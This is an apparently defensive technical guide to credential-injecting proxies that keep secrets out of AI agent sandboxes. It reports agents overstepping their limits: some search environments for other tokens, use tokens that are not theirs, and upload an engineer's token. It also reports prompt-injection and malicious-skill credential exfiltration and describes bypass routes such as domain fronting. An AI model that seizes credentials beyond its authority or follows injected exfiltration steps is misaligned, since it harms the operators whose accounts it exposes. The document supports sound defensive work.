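# Credential-injecting proxies for AI workloads: keeping secrets from the workload and logging attempts to misuse them

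## Why an AI workload should not hold its own secrets

A credential-injecting proxy is a program that sits between an AI system and the online services the system uses. The proxy holds the passwords and access keys for those services and adds them to permitted requests after the requests leave the AI system, so the system can use a service without having the key to it. The proxy also logs which requests it forwards and which it refuses. This method matters mainly for agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a command shell, a browser or calls to other programs, because an agent that can access a key may disclose it.

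A secret is any value that proves identity or grants access, such as an API key (the string by which a program identifies itself to a service), an access token, a password or a private cryptographic key. A secret used to authenticate a request is also called a credential. Many of the secrets that agents use are bearer tokens. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, define a bearer token as one that anyone who has it can use in every way that any other holder can, so a copy works as well as the original. The client normally puts the token in a header, a labelled line at the top of a web request, and the service answers if the token is valid. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) concludes that a service receiving a static API key cannot tell the intended agent from a compromised one.

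A proxy receives a program's network requests and forwards them to their destinations. Operators use proxies to control egress, the traffic that leaves a machine or network. They block every other way out and give the proxy a list of destinations it may contact. A credential-injecting proxy can enforce that list and also attach the secret to the requests it forwards. The workload is the program that sends those requests, either the agent itself or code that the agent runs. It normally runs in a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine.

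### How a program ordinarily gets its keys

The simplest way to give a workload a secret is an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can read its key from a variable called ANTHROPIC_API_KEY. The other common place for secrets is a file, such as a configuration file in the project directory or the file in the user's home directory where Amazon's cloud tools look for their keys.

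Larger organisations often run a secrets manager, a server that stores secrets centrally, checks who is requesting them and hands them out. This is better than keeping keys in scattered files. *AI Identity* (2026) describes how version 1.21 of HashiCorp Vault, a widely used secrets manager, lets an agent retrieve secrets by presenting an identity document, without a separate password for Vault. That removes the problem of where to keep the first password, but, as with keys in files, the agent still ends up holding the secret.

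Conventional software can tolerably hold its own secrets because a programmer decided in advance what happens to the key. The code reads it, puts it in a header and does nothing else with it, and a reviewer can check this. An odd sentence in an invoice does not cause a payroll program to send its configuration file to a stranger.

An agent's model chooses commands while it runs, based on the text in its context, and much of that text comes from web pages, documents and emails that nobody has vetted. Anything a command prints, including a secret, also enters the context and can pass from there into logs, messages and code that the agent writes. The problem, as Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) write in *CapSeal*, is that the agent "can both use and reveal the same bearer credential".

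Telling the model not to reveal the key does not fix this. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) rejects the model outright as a point of enforcement. That paper comes from the makers of a competing remedy, a commercial credential vault, but Anthropic, which has an incentive to speak well of its models, holds much the same view. It says that defences inside a model influence what the model tends to do but do not limit what it is able to do.

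*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) reports on nine agents that a healthcare technology company ran in production on separate virtual machines. On 11 March 2026, an auditing agent with access to the whole fleet searched shell files, configuration files and working directories for exposed secrets. One agent's .bashrc, a script the shell runs at startup, exported 12 API keys, including a GitHub access token and credentials for Amazon's model service. A second agent's shell file exported another Amazon key. Two configuration files were readable by any process on the machine (Maiti's text and table differ on which agent owned one of them). Six of the nine machines had no finding above low severity, and the company fixed the four serious findings the same day.

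These figures are self-reported by a single author, cover a small fleet, and show exposure rather than theft. But less than a month earlier, the company had built a hardened machine image that locked the credential directory and tightened file permissions, so keeping credentials stored securely seems to be harder than designing a way to do it.

### How secrets get out

A secret can leave a workload because an attacker steers the agent, because the model misjudges a situation unprompted, or because code the workload installed steals it. These causes should be considered separately because a defence against one may not work against another. For example, a filter for suspicious text does not stop a software package from reading the secret directly from the environment.

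Outside attackers mostly use prompt injection, in which they plant text in something the agent reads and the agent follows it as an instruction, although it didn't come from the user. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these attackers from those who can write into the agent's input, either as users or by slipping text into what an innocent user submits.

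Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an attack that a researcher staged inside the company in February 2026. The researcher emailed an unsuspecting employee a prompt and asked them, as a colleague might, to paste it into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine task instructions, but one step told Claude to read the employee's AWS credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs.

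The figure measures how reliably one prompt worked, not how often phishing succeeds. It is still far higher than Anthropic's result on a prompt-injection benchmark, where attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 (since superseded) succeeded in roughly 0.1% of single attempts and 5–6% of cases after 100 adaptive attempts. The gap probably has to do with where the instruction came from. Defences in the model are built around the user's intent, and here the user had typed the instruction, so a classifier had nothing anomalous to detect. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing. It concludes that only controls on the environment work in such a case, by keeping the credentials file out of reach and blocking the outgoing request regardless of why it was made.

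An AI workload can disclose secrets even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the company's internal log. One agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and, without asking, searched environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic calls this behaviour "overeager", meaning that the model understands the goal and is trying to help, but goes beyond what the user would approve.

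Press accounts of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, provide similar evidence. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes a passage on "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during internal pilot use, and The American Bazaar reports that the model once used a GitHub token that was not its own and once used a Slack token it found in its environment. All of this is anecdotal, with no figure for how often such incidents occur. According to Anthropic's system card, the model's overall rate of misaligned behaviour is about the same as its predecessor's.

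A person approving each command may not catch these steps. Claude Code's users accepted about 93% of the permission prompts they saw, which suggests they weren't reading them closely. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, new sessions on several subscription plans have, since 14 August 2026, started in a mode where a classifier approves commands instead. When Anthropic first described that classifier, it let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. Those error rates are reasonable for a filter, but too high if the classifier is the only thing protecting a production key.

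A malicious dependency is hostile third-party code that the workload runs. It does not need to manipulate a model, because it runs with the workload's privileges and can read whatever the workload can. The best evidence concerns skills, which are add-on packages of written instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular task. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew a stratified random sample of 17,022 skills from a snapshot of the 170,226 on the SkillsMP marketplace. Keyword searches and code analysis narrowed the sample to 3,156 candidates. They ran each candidate under Claude Code in a container stocked with fake credentials, three times on an ordinary task and three times with hostile instructions planted in the material the skill processed. Three of the researchers then reviewed the 1,427 skills that had shown something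 suspicious.

The sample included 520 skills with confirmed leakage, or 3.1%. Among the 8,679 skills that contained credential-related terms, just over half the sample, the rate was about 6%. Eighty-three of the 520 were malicious. One advertised weather forecasts while its script read the user's credential file and sent the contents to an attacker.

The issues in the other 437 skills were merely careless mistakes, but of a kind that agents make worse. Debugging output and similar exposure accounted for 1,007 of these 1,371 issues (73.5%). A developer who prints a token while testing a conventional program sees it in a terminal and forgets about it. Agent frameworks feed printed output back into the model's context, so anyone who can question the agent, or plant text for it to read, can ask for the token.

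Chen and colleagues also state that 466 of the 520 skills leaked during normal execution. That is hard to reconcile with their own classification, in which 237 leaked in at most one of the three ordinary runs and leaked credentials under attack. The study covers a single marketplace, and its code analysis did not follow a secret from one variable to another, so it will have missed some cases. After developers deleted hard-coded keys from their repositories, the same keys survived in more than 50 independent copies, so the dependable fix for a leaked key is to revoke it.

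### Using a secret without reading it

All these routes depend on the workload being able to read the secret. The workload only needs the service to accept its requests, and another component can arrange that. Anthropic writes that "if credentials never enter the sandbox, they can't be exfiltrated". This is true whether the attempt comes from a user, an attacker or the model itself, and no one has to detect it. In its guide to secure deployment, Anthropic recommends a proxy outside the agent's security boundary that adds credentials to outgoing requests. This protects only the secrets that stay outside the boundary, and Anthropic warns in the same guide that even a read-only copy of a code directory may contain some.

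The practice of keeping keys from the programs that use them predates AI agents. An SSH agent (a background program unrelated to AI) holds the private key with which a user logs in to remote machines. When a server issues a challenge, the login program passes it to the SSH agent, which returns a signature without revealing the key. Hardware security modules and cloud key services do the same for organisations, signing data that applications submit while keeping the key inside the module or service. Passkeys brought this approach to ordinary web logins, and *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes extending their hardware-held keys to AI agents.

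Each of these depends on cryptography in which the proof differs from the key. With a bearer token, such as an ordinary API key, the secret itself must be sent as proof. A signing service therefore cannot help, and the component that holds the key has to make or complete the request. Gateways did this for conventional software before agents existed, attaching a back-end password to requests from clients that never learned it. Envoy, a general-purpose proxy, has a filter that does this, and Anthropic's guide suggests it for agents.

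OAuth, the framework that includes Jones and Hardt's specification, gives the client a token with a stated scope and lifetime instead of the owner's credentials. The client can read and leak the token, but the token may permit much less than the owner's password would.

A secret has a value, which is the string of characters itself, and an authority, which is whatever the service will do for a request that carries it. An SSH agent protects the value. A process that can reach the agent cannot copy the key, but it can request signatures and log in wherever the key is accepted. An OAuth token's value is exposed, but its scope limits its authority and so the damage a thief can do. A credential-injecting proxy hides the value but leaves the authority unchanged. An attacker cannot steal the secret and use it later from another machine, and any misuse has to pass through the proxy while the workload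 still has access to it. However, an AI agent that follows an injected instruction can still send the proxy a well-formed request to delete a repository, and the proxy will add the token unless a rule forbids it. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a component with authority uses it for someone who has none. If the proxy adds an administrator's token to every request, the workload has an administrator's powers even though it never sees the token.

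## How a request gets its credential on the way out

A coding agent that has finished a bug fix often opens a pull request, a proposal on the code-hosting site GitHub to merge one branch of a repository into another. That takes a single web request to api.github.com, the address at which GitHub serves programs. The agent in this example has no GitHub token. It has a placeholder, a worthless stand-in value, in the environment variable where its tools expect to find one. The request leaves the sandbox like this:

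```http
POST /repos/example-org/billing/pulls HTTP/1.1
Host: api.github.com
Authorization: Bearer proxy-managed
Content-Type: application/json

{"title": "Fix rounding", "head": "fix-rounding", "base": "main"}
```

GitHub receives this:

```http
POST /repos/example-org/billing/pulls HTTP/1.1
Host: api.github.com
Authorization: Bearer REAL-GITHUB-TOKEN
Content-Type: application/json

{"title": "Fix rounding", "head": "fix-rounding", "base": "main"}
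```

Only the Authorization line has changed. The placeholder "proxy-managed" comes from Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in isolation on a developer's computer. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, a proxy on that computer intercepts the sandbox's requests, looks up the matching credential and overwrites the header before forwarding them. Other products differ in the details, and almost everything public about them comes from their makers' documentation, which describes how they are meant to behave.

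### From the sandbox to GitHub and back

The request first has to reach the proxy. Usually the operator sets the environment variables HTTP_PROXY and HTTPS_PROXY, which most command-line tools and libraries read. The client then connects to the proxy and sends a CONNECT message naming its destination, such as api.github.com on port 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic. Alternatively, the network can redirect traffic to a transparent proxy, whether or not the client reads those variables. Freestyle's *Inspect sandbox traffic with mitmproxy* describes this setup for the company's hosted sandboxes, where firewall rules redirect TCP ports 80 and 443 to the proxy and reject UDP port 443. HTTP/3, the newest version of the web protocol, runs over UDP, so blocking that port makes its clients fall back to a version the proxy can read.

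The proxy now has a connection but can't read the traffic, which is encrypted with TLS. This protocol is designed partly to keep out intermediaries. The server presents a certificate tying its cryptographic key to the name api.github.com, and the client checks that a certificate authority (CA) it trusts has signed the certificate. An ordinary proxy forwards the encrypted bytes and, as Anthropic points out, cannot add a credential to them.

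TLS interception lets the proxy put a credential into an encrypted request by giving the workload one more CA to trust, which the proxy controls. *TLS interception*, from the documentation for the sandbox program microsandbox, describes the sequence. When the workload opens a connection to api.github.com, the proxy generates a certificate for that name, signs it with its own CA and presents it to the workload, which accepts it. The proxy then opens a second TLS connection to the real server and passes data between the two connections. The request is in plaintext inside the proxy, so the proxy can change the header.

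Anyone who obtains a CA's private key can impersonate any website to every workload that trusts that CA, so a stolen key does more harm when more workloads share it. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes the narrowest arrangement, in which each sandbox gets its own short-lived CA and the private key stays outside the sandbox. By default, microsandbox stores one CA on disk and reuses it for every sandbox on the machine, though operators can supply their own. Infisical, a secrets-management company, keeps its root key on its server and gives each proxy an intermediate certificate that lasts seven days. The proxy can use it to sign certificates for individual hosts but not to create further CAs. This suits a proxy shared by many agents, because a stolen proxy key stops working within a week.

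Interception fails with some programs because they use pinning, which means they accept only a certificate or key that their developers built in and reject the proxy's substitute. Operators can exempt the hosts these programs contact, but the proxy then can't inject credentials into requests to those hosts. Varlock is a tool that supplies programs with configuration and secrets. Its *Credential proxy* intercepts only HTTP/1.1, so it doesn't support WebSockets or gRPC, two protocols for longer-lived or faster connections, on hosts that have an injection rule. It leaves traffic to all other hosts encrypted, so it can't read cookies and message bodies it doesn't need.

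A proxy that serves several workloads must know which one is calling, since one may have access to GitHub while another does not. With an explicit CONNECT message, it can identify the caller before decrypting anything. Infisical's proxy expects a short-lived identity token in HTTP's proxy authentication header. It returns status 407 if the token is missing and 403 if it is expired or revoked. The agent can leak this token, but the token cannot fetch a secret. It only lets its holder send requests through the proxy to services that agent could already use. Anyone who can reach the proxy could still misuse a stolen token, so Infisical advises operators to accept connections only from the machines that run agents. Cloudflare's platform identifies the calling container to the proxy, so the workload has no identity token to copy.

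The proxy then looks for an injection rule, which sets the secret to add, the requests that get it, and where in the request it goes. The rule here covers api.github.com and puts the GitHub token in the Authorization header after the word "Bearer". According to Infisical's *Proxied services*, when several rules match, an exact host name takes precedence over a wildcard, then a rule with a specific port over one without, then the rule with the longest matching path. If no rule matches, Infisical's and Varlock's proxies forward the request without a credential by default, but both can block it instead.

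Once the proxy has a rule, it needs the secret. Docker can take it from the operating system's keychain or run a command on the host, such as `gh auth token`, which prints the token of the developer's own GitHub login. Any helper program that such a command uses must be stored where the sandbox can't write, because a workload that could edit the helper could run its own code on the host. Docker caches the result for 55 minutes by default. Infisical's proxy keeps secrets in memory and refreshes them every 60 seconds, and Cloudflare's picks up a changed secret on the next request. These intervals determine how long the proxy keeps sending an old token after the operator replaces it. If the operator has already revoked the old token at GitHub, those requests fail.

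If Infisical's proxy lacks permission to read the secret, it forwards the request as the agent sent it. Nothing leaks, but GitHub returns an authentication error that doesn't identify the cause. In Anthropic's log, the agent that searched for other tokens did so after an authentication error. It would probably be better for both the agent and the person debugging it if the proxy returned its own "credential unavailable" error.

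Before writing the real token, the proxy should remove any authentication header the workload supplied. Otherwise the request could carry two Authorization headers, and GitHub's software would determine which one to use. An attacker can also plant an instruction containing a token for their own GitHub account, which the agent can use to upload private code there. An egress allowlist doesn't stop this because the traffic goes to a permitted host. If the proxy replaces the header every time, the upload runs under the operator's account and succeeds only where that account has access. If a service also accepts credentials in a second header or in the URL, the proxy should remove those too.

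The proxy must also verify GitHub's certificate before it sends anything. The workload can't do this itself because it sees only the certificate the proxy made. If the proxy skipped the check, the connection would be less secure than it would be without the proxy. Varlock's proxy injects a secret only after verifying the server against public CAs, and refuses to inject into unencrypted connections or ones with self-signed certificates. Infisical's proxy verifies encrypted connections in the normal way but also adds credentials to plain HTTP requests for internal services, which Infisical advises operators to keep inside the same trusted network. The proxy rejects plain requests for https:// addresses, so a workload can't use it to strip the encryption.

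GitHub creates the pull request and replies with its details, which the proxy returns to the workload over the workload's encrypted connection. The proxy also logs a decision record for each request, with the verdict and the reason for it. *Credential proxy*, a tutorial from the software company ZenML, shows the exchange with a mock wiki in place of GitHub. The command in the sandbox contains no token. The proxy's log shows that the proxy injected an Authorization header for the wiki's host, and the wiki's log shows that a bearer token arrived and the wiki replied successfully.

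### Binding a secret to its host

Host binding restricts a secret to named destination hosts. A request specifies its destination in three places, all controlled by the workload, so checking the binding takes more than one string comparison. The connection target is the host and port in the CONNECT message or, with a transparent proxy, the IP address the client dialled. The TLS name (Server Name Indication, or SNI) is the host name a client sends at the start of an encrypted connection so that a server hosting many sites can present the right certificate. The Host header, inside the encrypted request, identifies the requested site. HTTP/2 carries the same information in the `:authority` field. In a legitimate request to open a GitHub pull request, the host in all three places is `api.github.com`, or one of its IP addresses for the connection target behind a transparent proxy.

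A hostile program can make the connection target, the TLS name and the Host header disagree. If a proxy chose the secret by the Host header but connected to whatever target the client named, a program could put GitHub in the header, connect to its own server and receive the GitHub token. In domain fronting, the connection target and TLS name point to a permitted site, while the Host header names a different site behind the same shared infrastructure. Anthropic warns that code in its lightweight sandbox could use domain fronting, because by default the sandbox's proxy relies on the host name the client supplies and does not decrypt the traffic. On connections it intercepts, microsandbox can check that the TLS name and the Host header match.

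A sound binding therefore lets the proxy inject this token only when the connection target is api.github.com on port 443, the TLS name and Host header are both api.github.com, and the server presents a valid certificate for that name. The certificate matters most because the workload cannot fake it. Under a transparent proxy, the target is only an IP address, and the certificate shows whether GitHub is at that address. The proxy can also ignore the address and look up the host name itself. Comparisons should ignore case, as Infisical's do, and the rule should include the port, because an Infisical pattern without one matches every port.

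Wildcards bind a credential to more hosts, and how many more depends on the product. For Infisical and Docker, `*.github.com` covers api.github.com but not names with more parts, such as v2.api.github.com. Docker has a separate pattern, `**`, for any number of parts. In Cloudflare's allow and deny lists, `*` matches any sequence of characters, according to Cloudflare's *Handle outbound traffic*, so `*.github.com` covers names of any depth. Without the dot, `*github.com` also covers notgithub.com, which could belong to anyone. Even a correct wildcard covers any matching subdomain the owner adds later, including those that serve user-uploaded content or run test software.

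Built-in rules can also cover more hosts than a task needs, or omit one it does need. Docker's built-in GitHub service injects the token into requests to six hosts, including raw.githubusercontent.com and two addresses for GitHub's coding assistant. Pushing the branch over HTTPS needs github.com, and opening the pull request needs only api.github.com. The service omits npm.pkg.github.com, where GitHub hosts JavaScript packages, so an agent that installs private packages needs a separate rule. An operator should check the list of hosts rather than infer it from the service's name.

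The proxy has to repeat the host check after a redirect, a reply that sends the client to another address. GitHub, for example, redirects requests for a repository archive to a separate download host. If the proxy returns the redirect to the workload, it checks the workload's new request and adds no token for a host outside the binding. If the proxy follows the redirect itself, as many HTTP libraries do by default, it can send the real token to the new host. Libraries commonly drop the Authorization header when the host changes, but many keep a custom header such as `x-api-key`. A proxy should either return redirects to the workload or build each redirected request from the workload's original, which has no credential, and repeat the host check before adding one.

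A container registry, which stores packaged software images, may answer a request by naming another server where the client should log in. If the proxy accepted any address, a malicious or compromised registry could have the stored password sent to any server. Docker's proxy accepts login addresses on the registry's own host and a few built-in pairings of registry and login server. For any other login server, the operator has to specify an HTTPS address, and the host and path must match it exactly, so even an added trailing slash causes a refusal.

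### Overwriting a header or replacing a placeholder

Docker's built-in services overwrite the whole authentication header, replacing whatever the workload put there. This works for any service that expects its credential in one fixed header, as most web APIs do. The workload cannot control where the secret goes or supply its own token in that header. But the proxy authenticates every matching request, including those that need no credential. If a program requests a public repository anonymously, for example, the proxy still adds the developer's token.

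With replacement, the proxy instead searches the outgoing request for the placeholder and swaps in the real value wherever the rule permits. Docker's experimental custom secrets feature generates a random placeholder, stores it in an environment variable the operator chooses, and replaces it in the headers of requests to the named hosts. Alibaba Cloud's *Outbound request header transformation* describes both replacement in header values and overwriting. Infisical's Agent Proxy can replace placeholders in the path, the query string (the parameters after a question mark in a web address), the headers or the body, and the operator selects which of these it searches.

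Infisical (2026) announced the general availability of Agent Proxy on 30 July 2026, but has since deprecated it and blocked the creation of new rules. Existing rules still work for now. Infisical states that the replacement, Agent Vault, can also either attach a header or replace a placeholder.

Some services and clients require the proxy to replace a placeholder rather than overwrite a header. The messaging service Telegram expects a bot's token in the URL path, so overwriting a header doesn't work. Some clients check a key's format before sending a request. Varlock's example for the payment company Stripe passes this check with a placeholder made of the Stripe test key prefix followed by zeros. Infisical adds that agents often won't attempt a call without a realistic-looking key. Replacement also allows two credentials for the same host, such as a read-only token and a write token, because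 each has its own placeholder.

The proxy searches for the placeholder's exact text, which causes failures that are hard to spot. When Git logs in over HTTPS, for example, it joins the username and token and encodes them as one string, so the search misses the placeholder. Infisical's header rewriting handles this case by building the encoded header from a separate username and password. According to Infisical's documentation, Agent Proxy also leaves compressed bodies and bodies over 10 MiB unchanged. If the workload sends an attacker's token instead of the placeholder, a proxy that only replaces placeholders finds nothing to replace and forwards the token.

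Replacing placeholders in the request body can expose the secret. Suppose the rule for api.github.com allowed it, and the agent put the placeholder in a pull request's description, which is sent in the body. The agent might do this because of an injected instruction, or because it pasted in its environment while describing a bug. The proxy would substitute the real token, and GitHub would store it in the description. The workload could then read the token there, as could everyone else with access to the repository. Host binding would not prevent this, since the proxy would send the token only to GitHub.

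Replacement should cover only the header the service uses for authentication, because a service normally checks that header and does not keep it as content. URLs are riskier because services write them to logs and quote them in error messages, so replacement in the path should be limited to hosts that require it, such as Telegram's. Allowing replacement in any header is also broader than necessary, since some services record other headers, such as the one identifying the client program. Infisical calls the choice of where to search "the security boundary", and a rule that names a single header is narrower than any replacement option it offers.

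A service can also send the authentication header back. Infisical's setup guide uses this to confirm that injection works. The user binds a worthless test key to postman-echo.com, which returns whatever headers it receives, and the real value appears in the reply. With a production key, this would reveal the secret to the workload, so debugging and echo services don't belong in a production rule. Varlock's proxy turns secrets in replies back into placeholders, but it looks only for exact matches in uncompressed text of up to 2 MB, and the workload can request compression. Varlock treats this as a backup and advises binding secrets only to hosts that can be trusted not to return them.

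### Handlers and gateway addresses

Cloudflare lets operators write a small program, or handler, for each host instead of filling in a rule. The handler runs outside the sandbox, receives each request to that host and can change it, log it or refuse it. Cloudflare's sample code writes a secret into a header named `x-auth-token` for github.com. For the pull request, the host and the header both have to change:

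```ts
MySandbox.outboundByHost = {
  "api.github.com": (incoming, env) => {
    const outgoing = new Request(incoming);
    outgoing.headers.set("Authorization", `Bearer ${env.GITHUB_TOKEN}`);
    return fetch(outgoing);
  },
};
```

The `set` call replaces any Authorization header the workload supplied and leaves the other headers unchanged. The handler also receives the container's ID, so it can look up a different token for each sandbox and give two agents different access to the same repository. Trusted code can attach or remove handlers while the sandbox is running, for instance to allow access to GitHub only during setup. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) argues that code is also useful when a service's own permissions are too coarse, because the operator can write finer ones.

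Handlers fit best when the credential depends on the workload or the task, or when the proxy has to calculate it, as with a signature. A mistake in a handler can send a secret to the wrong place, as a bad rule can, but it is harder to find in code than in a list of hosts and headers. Handlers also miss HTTPS requests when interception is off. Cloudflare's Sandboxes intercept HTTPS by default, according to its documentation. On its more general Containers product, the operator has to turn interception on. Until then, a handler written to block certain requests can block only unencrypted ones.

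A gateway address avoids interception. The operator configures the client to call the proxy as if it were the service, and the proxy adds the credential and forwards the request to the real service. For example, when ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL is set to the proxy's address, Claude Code sends its model requests there in plaintext, so the workload doesn't have to trust an extra CA. Host binding is also simpler, because the gateway's configuration determines the destination, not the workload.

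However, the client must have a setting for the address it sends requests to, and each setting covers only one service, so ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL doesn't affect requests to GitHub. A GitHub client pointed at a gateway could open the pull request, but GitHub's replies contain full api.github.com URLs, such as the link to the next page of a long list. Unless the gateway rewrote these links, a client that followed one would bypass the gateway and send its request without a credential. Anthropic describes a variant in which the agent calls a purpose-built tool, such as one for Git commands, and a service outside the sandbox makes the authenticated request. This also avoids interception, but someone has to write and maintain a tool for each service.

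A gateway is therefore a good choice for the model's own API, where one client makes many calls to one address, and for programs that reject intercepted connections but let the operator change the address they call. Overwriting the header is the better default for GitHub and similar services, which agents reach through many tools. The workload only has to trust the proxy's CA, and it cannot choose the credential or where it goes in the request. The operator can add replacement or a handler for hosts that need one.

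## Handling credentials that are not a fixed header

Overwriting a header works when a service requires the same string in the same place on every request. Amazon's cloud services require a signature that differs for each request, OAuth services issue fresh tokens in their replies, and PostgreSQL requires a login before it accepts a query. A proxy can keep the secret from the workload in all these cases, but it needs separate code for each, and some programs stop working as a result.

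### Signing the request again

Amazon Web Services (AWS) issues keys in pairs. The access key ID names the key and travels with every request. The secret access key stays with the client, which uses it to compute a signature over the request. AWS repeats the computation and compares the results. The scheme is Signature Version 4, or SigV4, and AWS documents it in steps that come down to this:

```text
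canonical request = method, path, query string, headers,
                    names of the signed headers, SHA256(body)

string to sign    = "AWS4-HMAC-SHA256", time, scope,
                    SHA256(canonical request)

date key          = HMAC("AWS4" + secret access key, date)
region key        = HMAC(date key, region)
service key       = HMAC(region key, service)
signing key       = HMAC(service key, "aws4_request")

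signature         = HMAC(signing key, string to sign)
```

SHA256 is a hash function that reduces any data to a short fingerprint. HMAC is a keyed hash, which only someone with the key can compute. The canonical request is the request in a standard form, with query parameters sorted by name and header names in lower case, so that the client and AWS hash the same bytes. The signed headers must include the host and any header whose name starts with `x-amz-`. The scope is the date, region and service, and the four chained HMACs produce a signing key valid only for that combination. The client then writes the access key ID, the scope, the names of the signed headers and the signature into the Authorization header.

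Placeholder replacement fails for signed AWS requests because they do not contain the secret access key. A client with placeholder keys computes a well-formed signature that AWS would reject, so the proxy has to replace it with one computed from the real key. NVIDIA's *AWS SigV4 Credential Signing* describes this process in the company's OpenShell sandboxes, where both AWS key variables contain the word "placeholder" and the ordinary AWS tools sign with those values. The operator's policy names the service, and the proxy normally works out the region from the host name.

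The proxy in Varlock's *AWS SigV4 Plugin* takes the region and service from the scope in the placeholder signature instead, so one rule can serve many AWS services. Varlock's example rule covers every host under amazonaws.com, including other people's storage buckets, so the proxy would also sign an upload to an attacker's bucket. A better rule names the hosts the task needs and, for storage, the bucket.

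Leaking a signed request exposes less than leaking a bearer token, because someone who copies the request cannot change its host, path or query without invalidating the signature. For the same reason, the proxy must finish any other changes to those parts before it signs.

The request body causes most of the practical trouble because its hash is part of the signature. The signature goes in a header, so the proxy has to receive the whole body before it can forward any of the request. NVIDIA's proxy holds up to 10 MiB and rejects anything larger. Envoy's *AWS Request Signing* describes a similar filter that returns status 413 when a request exceeds its buffer. Both proxies can instead leave the body out of the signature and stream it, which suits large uploads to S3, Amazon's storage service. AWS then can't use the signature to detect changes to the body, although TLS still protects the body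 between the proxy and AWS.

Some clients split a large upload into chunks and sign each one, with each signature depending on the one before. NVIDIA's proxy cannot reproduce these signatures. The proxy from Aembit, a company that manages credentials for software, can do so unless the client compresses its requests. Aembit's proxy does not support pre-signed URLs, which carry the signature in the query string so that anyone with the link can, for instance, download a file. Clients create these links locally, without sending a request, so no proxy can re-sign them, and links made with placeholder keys fail. A trusted service outside the sandbox should generate the links instead. A working link is still a bearer secret until it expires.

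Temporary AWS keys come with a third value, the session token, which goes in the request alongside the signature. Some AWS services require it among the signed headers and others require it to be added after signing, so a proxy that handles many services must follow the right rule for each. Services outside AWS may have their own signing schemes. *Tokenized Tokens* describes a proxy called Tokenizer that can support such schemes by computing an HMAC over chosen parts of a request. With each request, the client sends an encrypted copy of the secret that only Tokenizer can decrypt.

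### Tokens that arrive in replies

With OAuth, the client usually has two tokens. It sends the access token with each API request. When that expires, it sends the longer-lived refresh token to the provider's token endpoint, a web address that issues tokens, and gets a new access token back. Many providers replace the refresh token at the same time. The reply looks like this:

```json
{
  "access_token": "REAL-ACCESS-TOKEN",
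  "refresh_token": "REAL-REFRESH-TOKEN",
  "token_type": "Bearer",
  "expires_in": 3600
}
```

A proxy that changes only outgoing requests would add the real refresh token to the request and then deliver this reply to the workload. The workload would have a working access token and the means to get more. The proxy therefore has to treat the reply as a secret too. Docker's *Kits v2*, the reference for one format of Docker's sandbox configuration files, describes how its proxy intercepts the reply, keeps the real tokens and passes on placeholders:

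```json
{
  "access_token": "placeholder-access",
  "refresh_token": "placeholder-refresh",
  "token_type": "Bearer",
  "expires_in": 3600
}
```

The client stores these as it would any tokens. The configuration names the token endpoint by host and path, and separately lists the API hosts that may receive the real access token. The expiry time should stay accurate, because the client uses it to decide when to refresh. If the provider issues a new refresh token at each refresh and cancels the old one, the proxy must save the new one before it responds to the client, or a crash could lose the token and force the user to sign in again.

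This method depends on the proxy recognising the tokens. Docker's newer kit format requires the provider to return the refresh token in a field named `refresh_token`, while the older format lets the operator specify other field names. A proxy should withhold any unfamiliar reply from a token endpoint, because forwarding it might give the workload the tokens. Docker also has a `passthrough` setting that sends the real reply into the sandbox, so operators should check for it when reviewing someone else's kit.

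Signing in from inside the sandbox can have the same effect. Docker's *Authenticate cloud agents* warns that an agent's interactive sign-in on the company's cloud service can write credentials to the sandbox's disk, and that templates and snapshots made from that sandbox can include them. Docker advises customers to set up credentials in its secret store before launching the agent.

If the program in the sandbox has no OAuth login of its own, the proxy can run the whole exchange and add the access token as an ordinary header. According to its source code, *nono-proxy 0.52.2* renews a token 30 seconds before expiry, so that it does not run out between the check and the request, and assumes a lifetime of one hour if the provider does not specify one. This design is simpler to secure than interception because the workload never contacts the token endpoint. Interception is for agents, such as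 Claude Code, that must manage their own login.

OAuth is the most common case of an API that returns new secrets, but AWS's Security Token Service (STS) does this too. Its AssumeRole operation returns a temporary access key ID, secret access key and session token. NVIDIA's documentation includes an example policy that gives a sandbox full access to STS, with the proxy signing the requests. If the operator's AWS permissions also allowed AssumeRole, and the proxy returned the reply unchanged, the workload would receive working keys that it could use anywhere until they expired. OpenShell's gateway can avoid this by calling AssumeRole itself and keeping the result.

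Secrets managers, login pages that set a session cookie, and endpoints that create API keys raise the same difficulty. Varlock searches replies for secrets, but only for values the proxy already has, so it misses a new key. The operator has to find these endpoints in the service's documentation and either block them or tell the proxy which fields to replace. Blocking is more dependable, and few coding tasks require an agent to create keys.

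### SSH keys

An SSH connection has no header for the proxy to rewrite, and the workload encrypts it all the way to the server. Docker Sandboxes uses agent forwarding instead. The SSH agent stays on the developer's machine, and Docker makes the agent's socket, a local channel for sending it requests, available inside the sandbox. Git can then get the signatures it needs for logins and commits from the agent, without access to the private keys.

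Any process in the sandbox can make the same requests, however, and can normally use every key the SSH agent has loaded. A developer's everyday agent may hold keys to production servers as well as to GitHub. Docker lets the operator choose which agent socket to forward, so it is better to forward a separate agent holding a single key made for this purpose. OpenSSH can also restrict a loaded key to named hosts or ask the user to confirm each use. Docker's network policy still controls which hosts the sandbox can reach over SSH, but a network proxy cannot inspect the commands the workload runs there.

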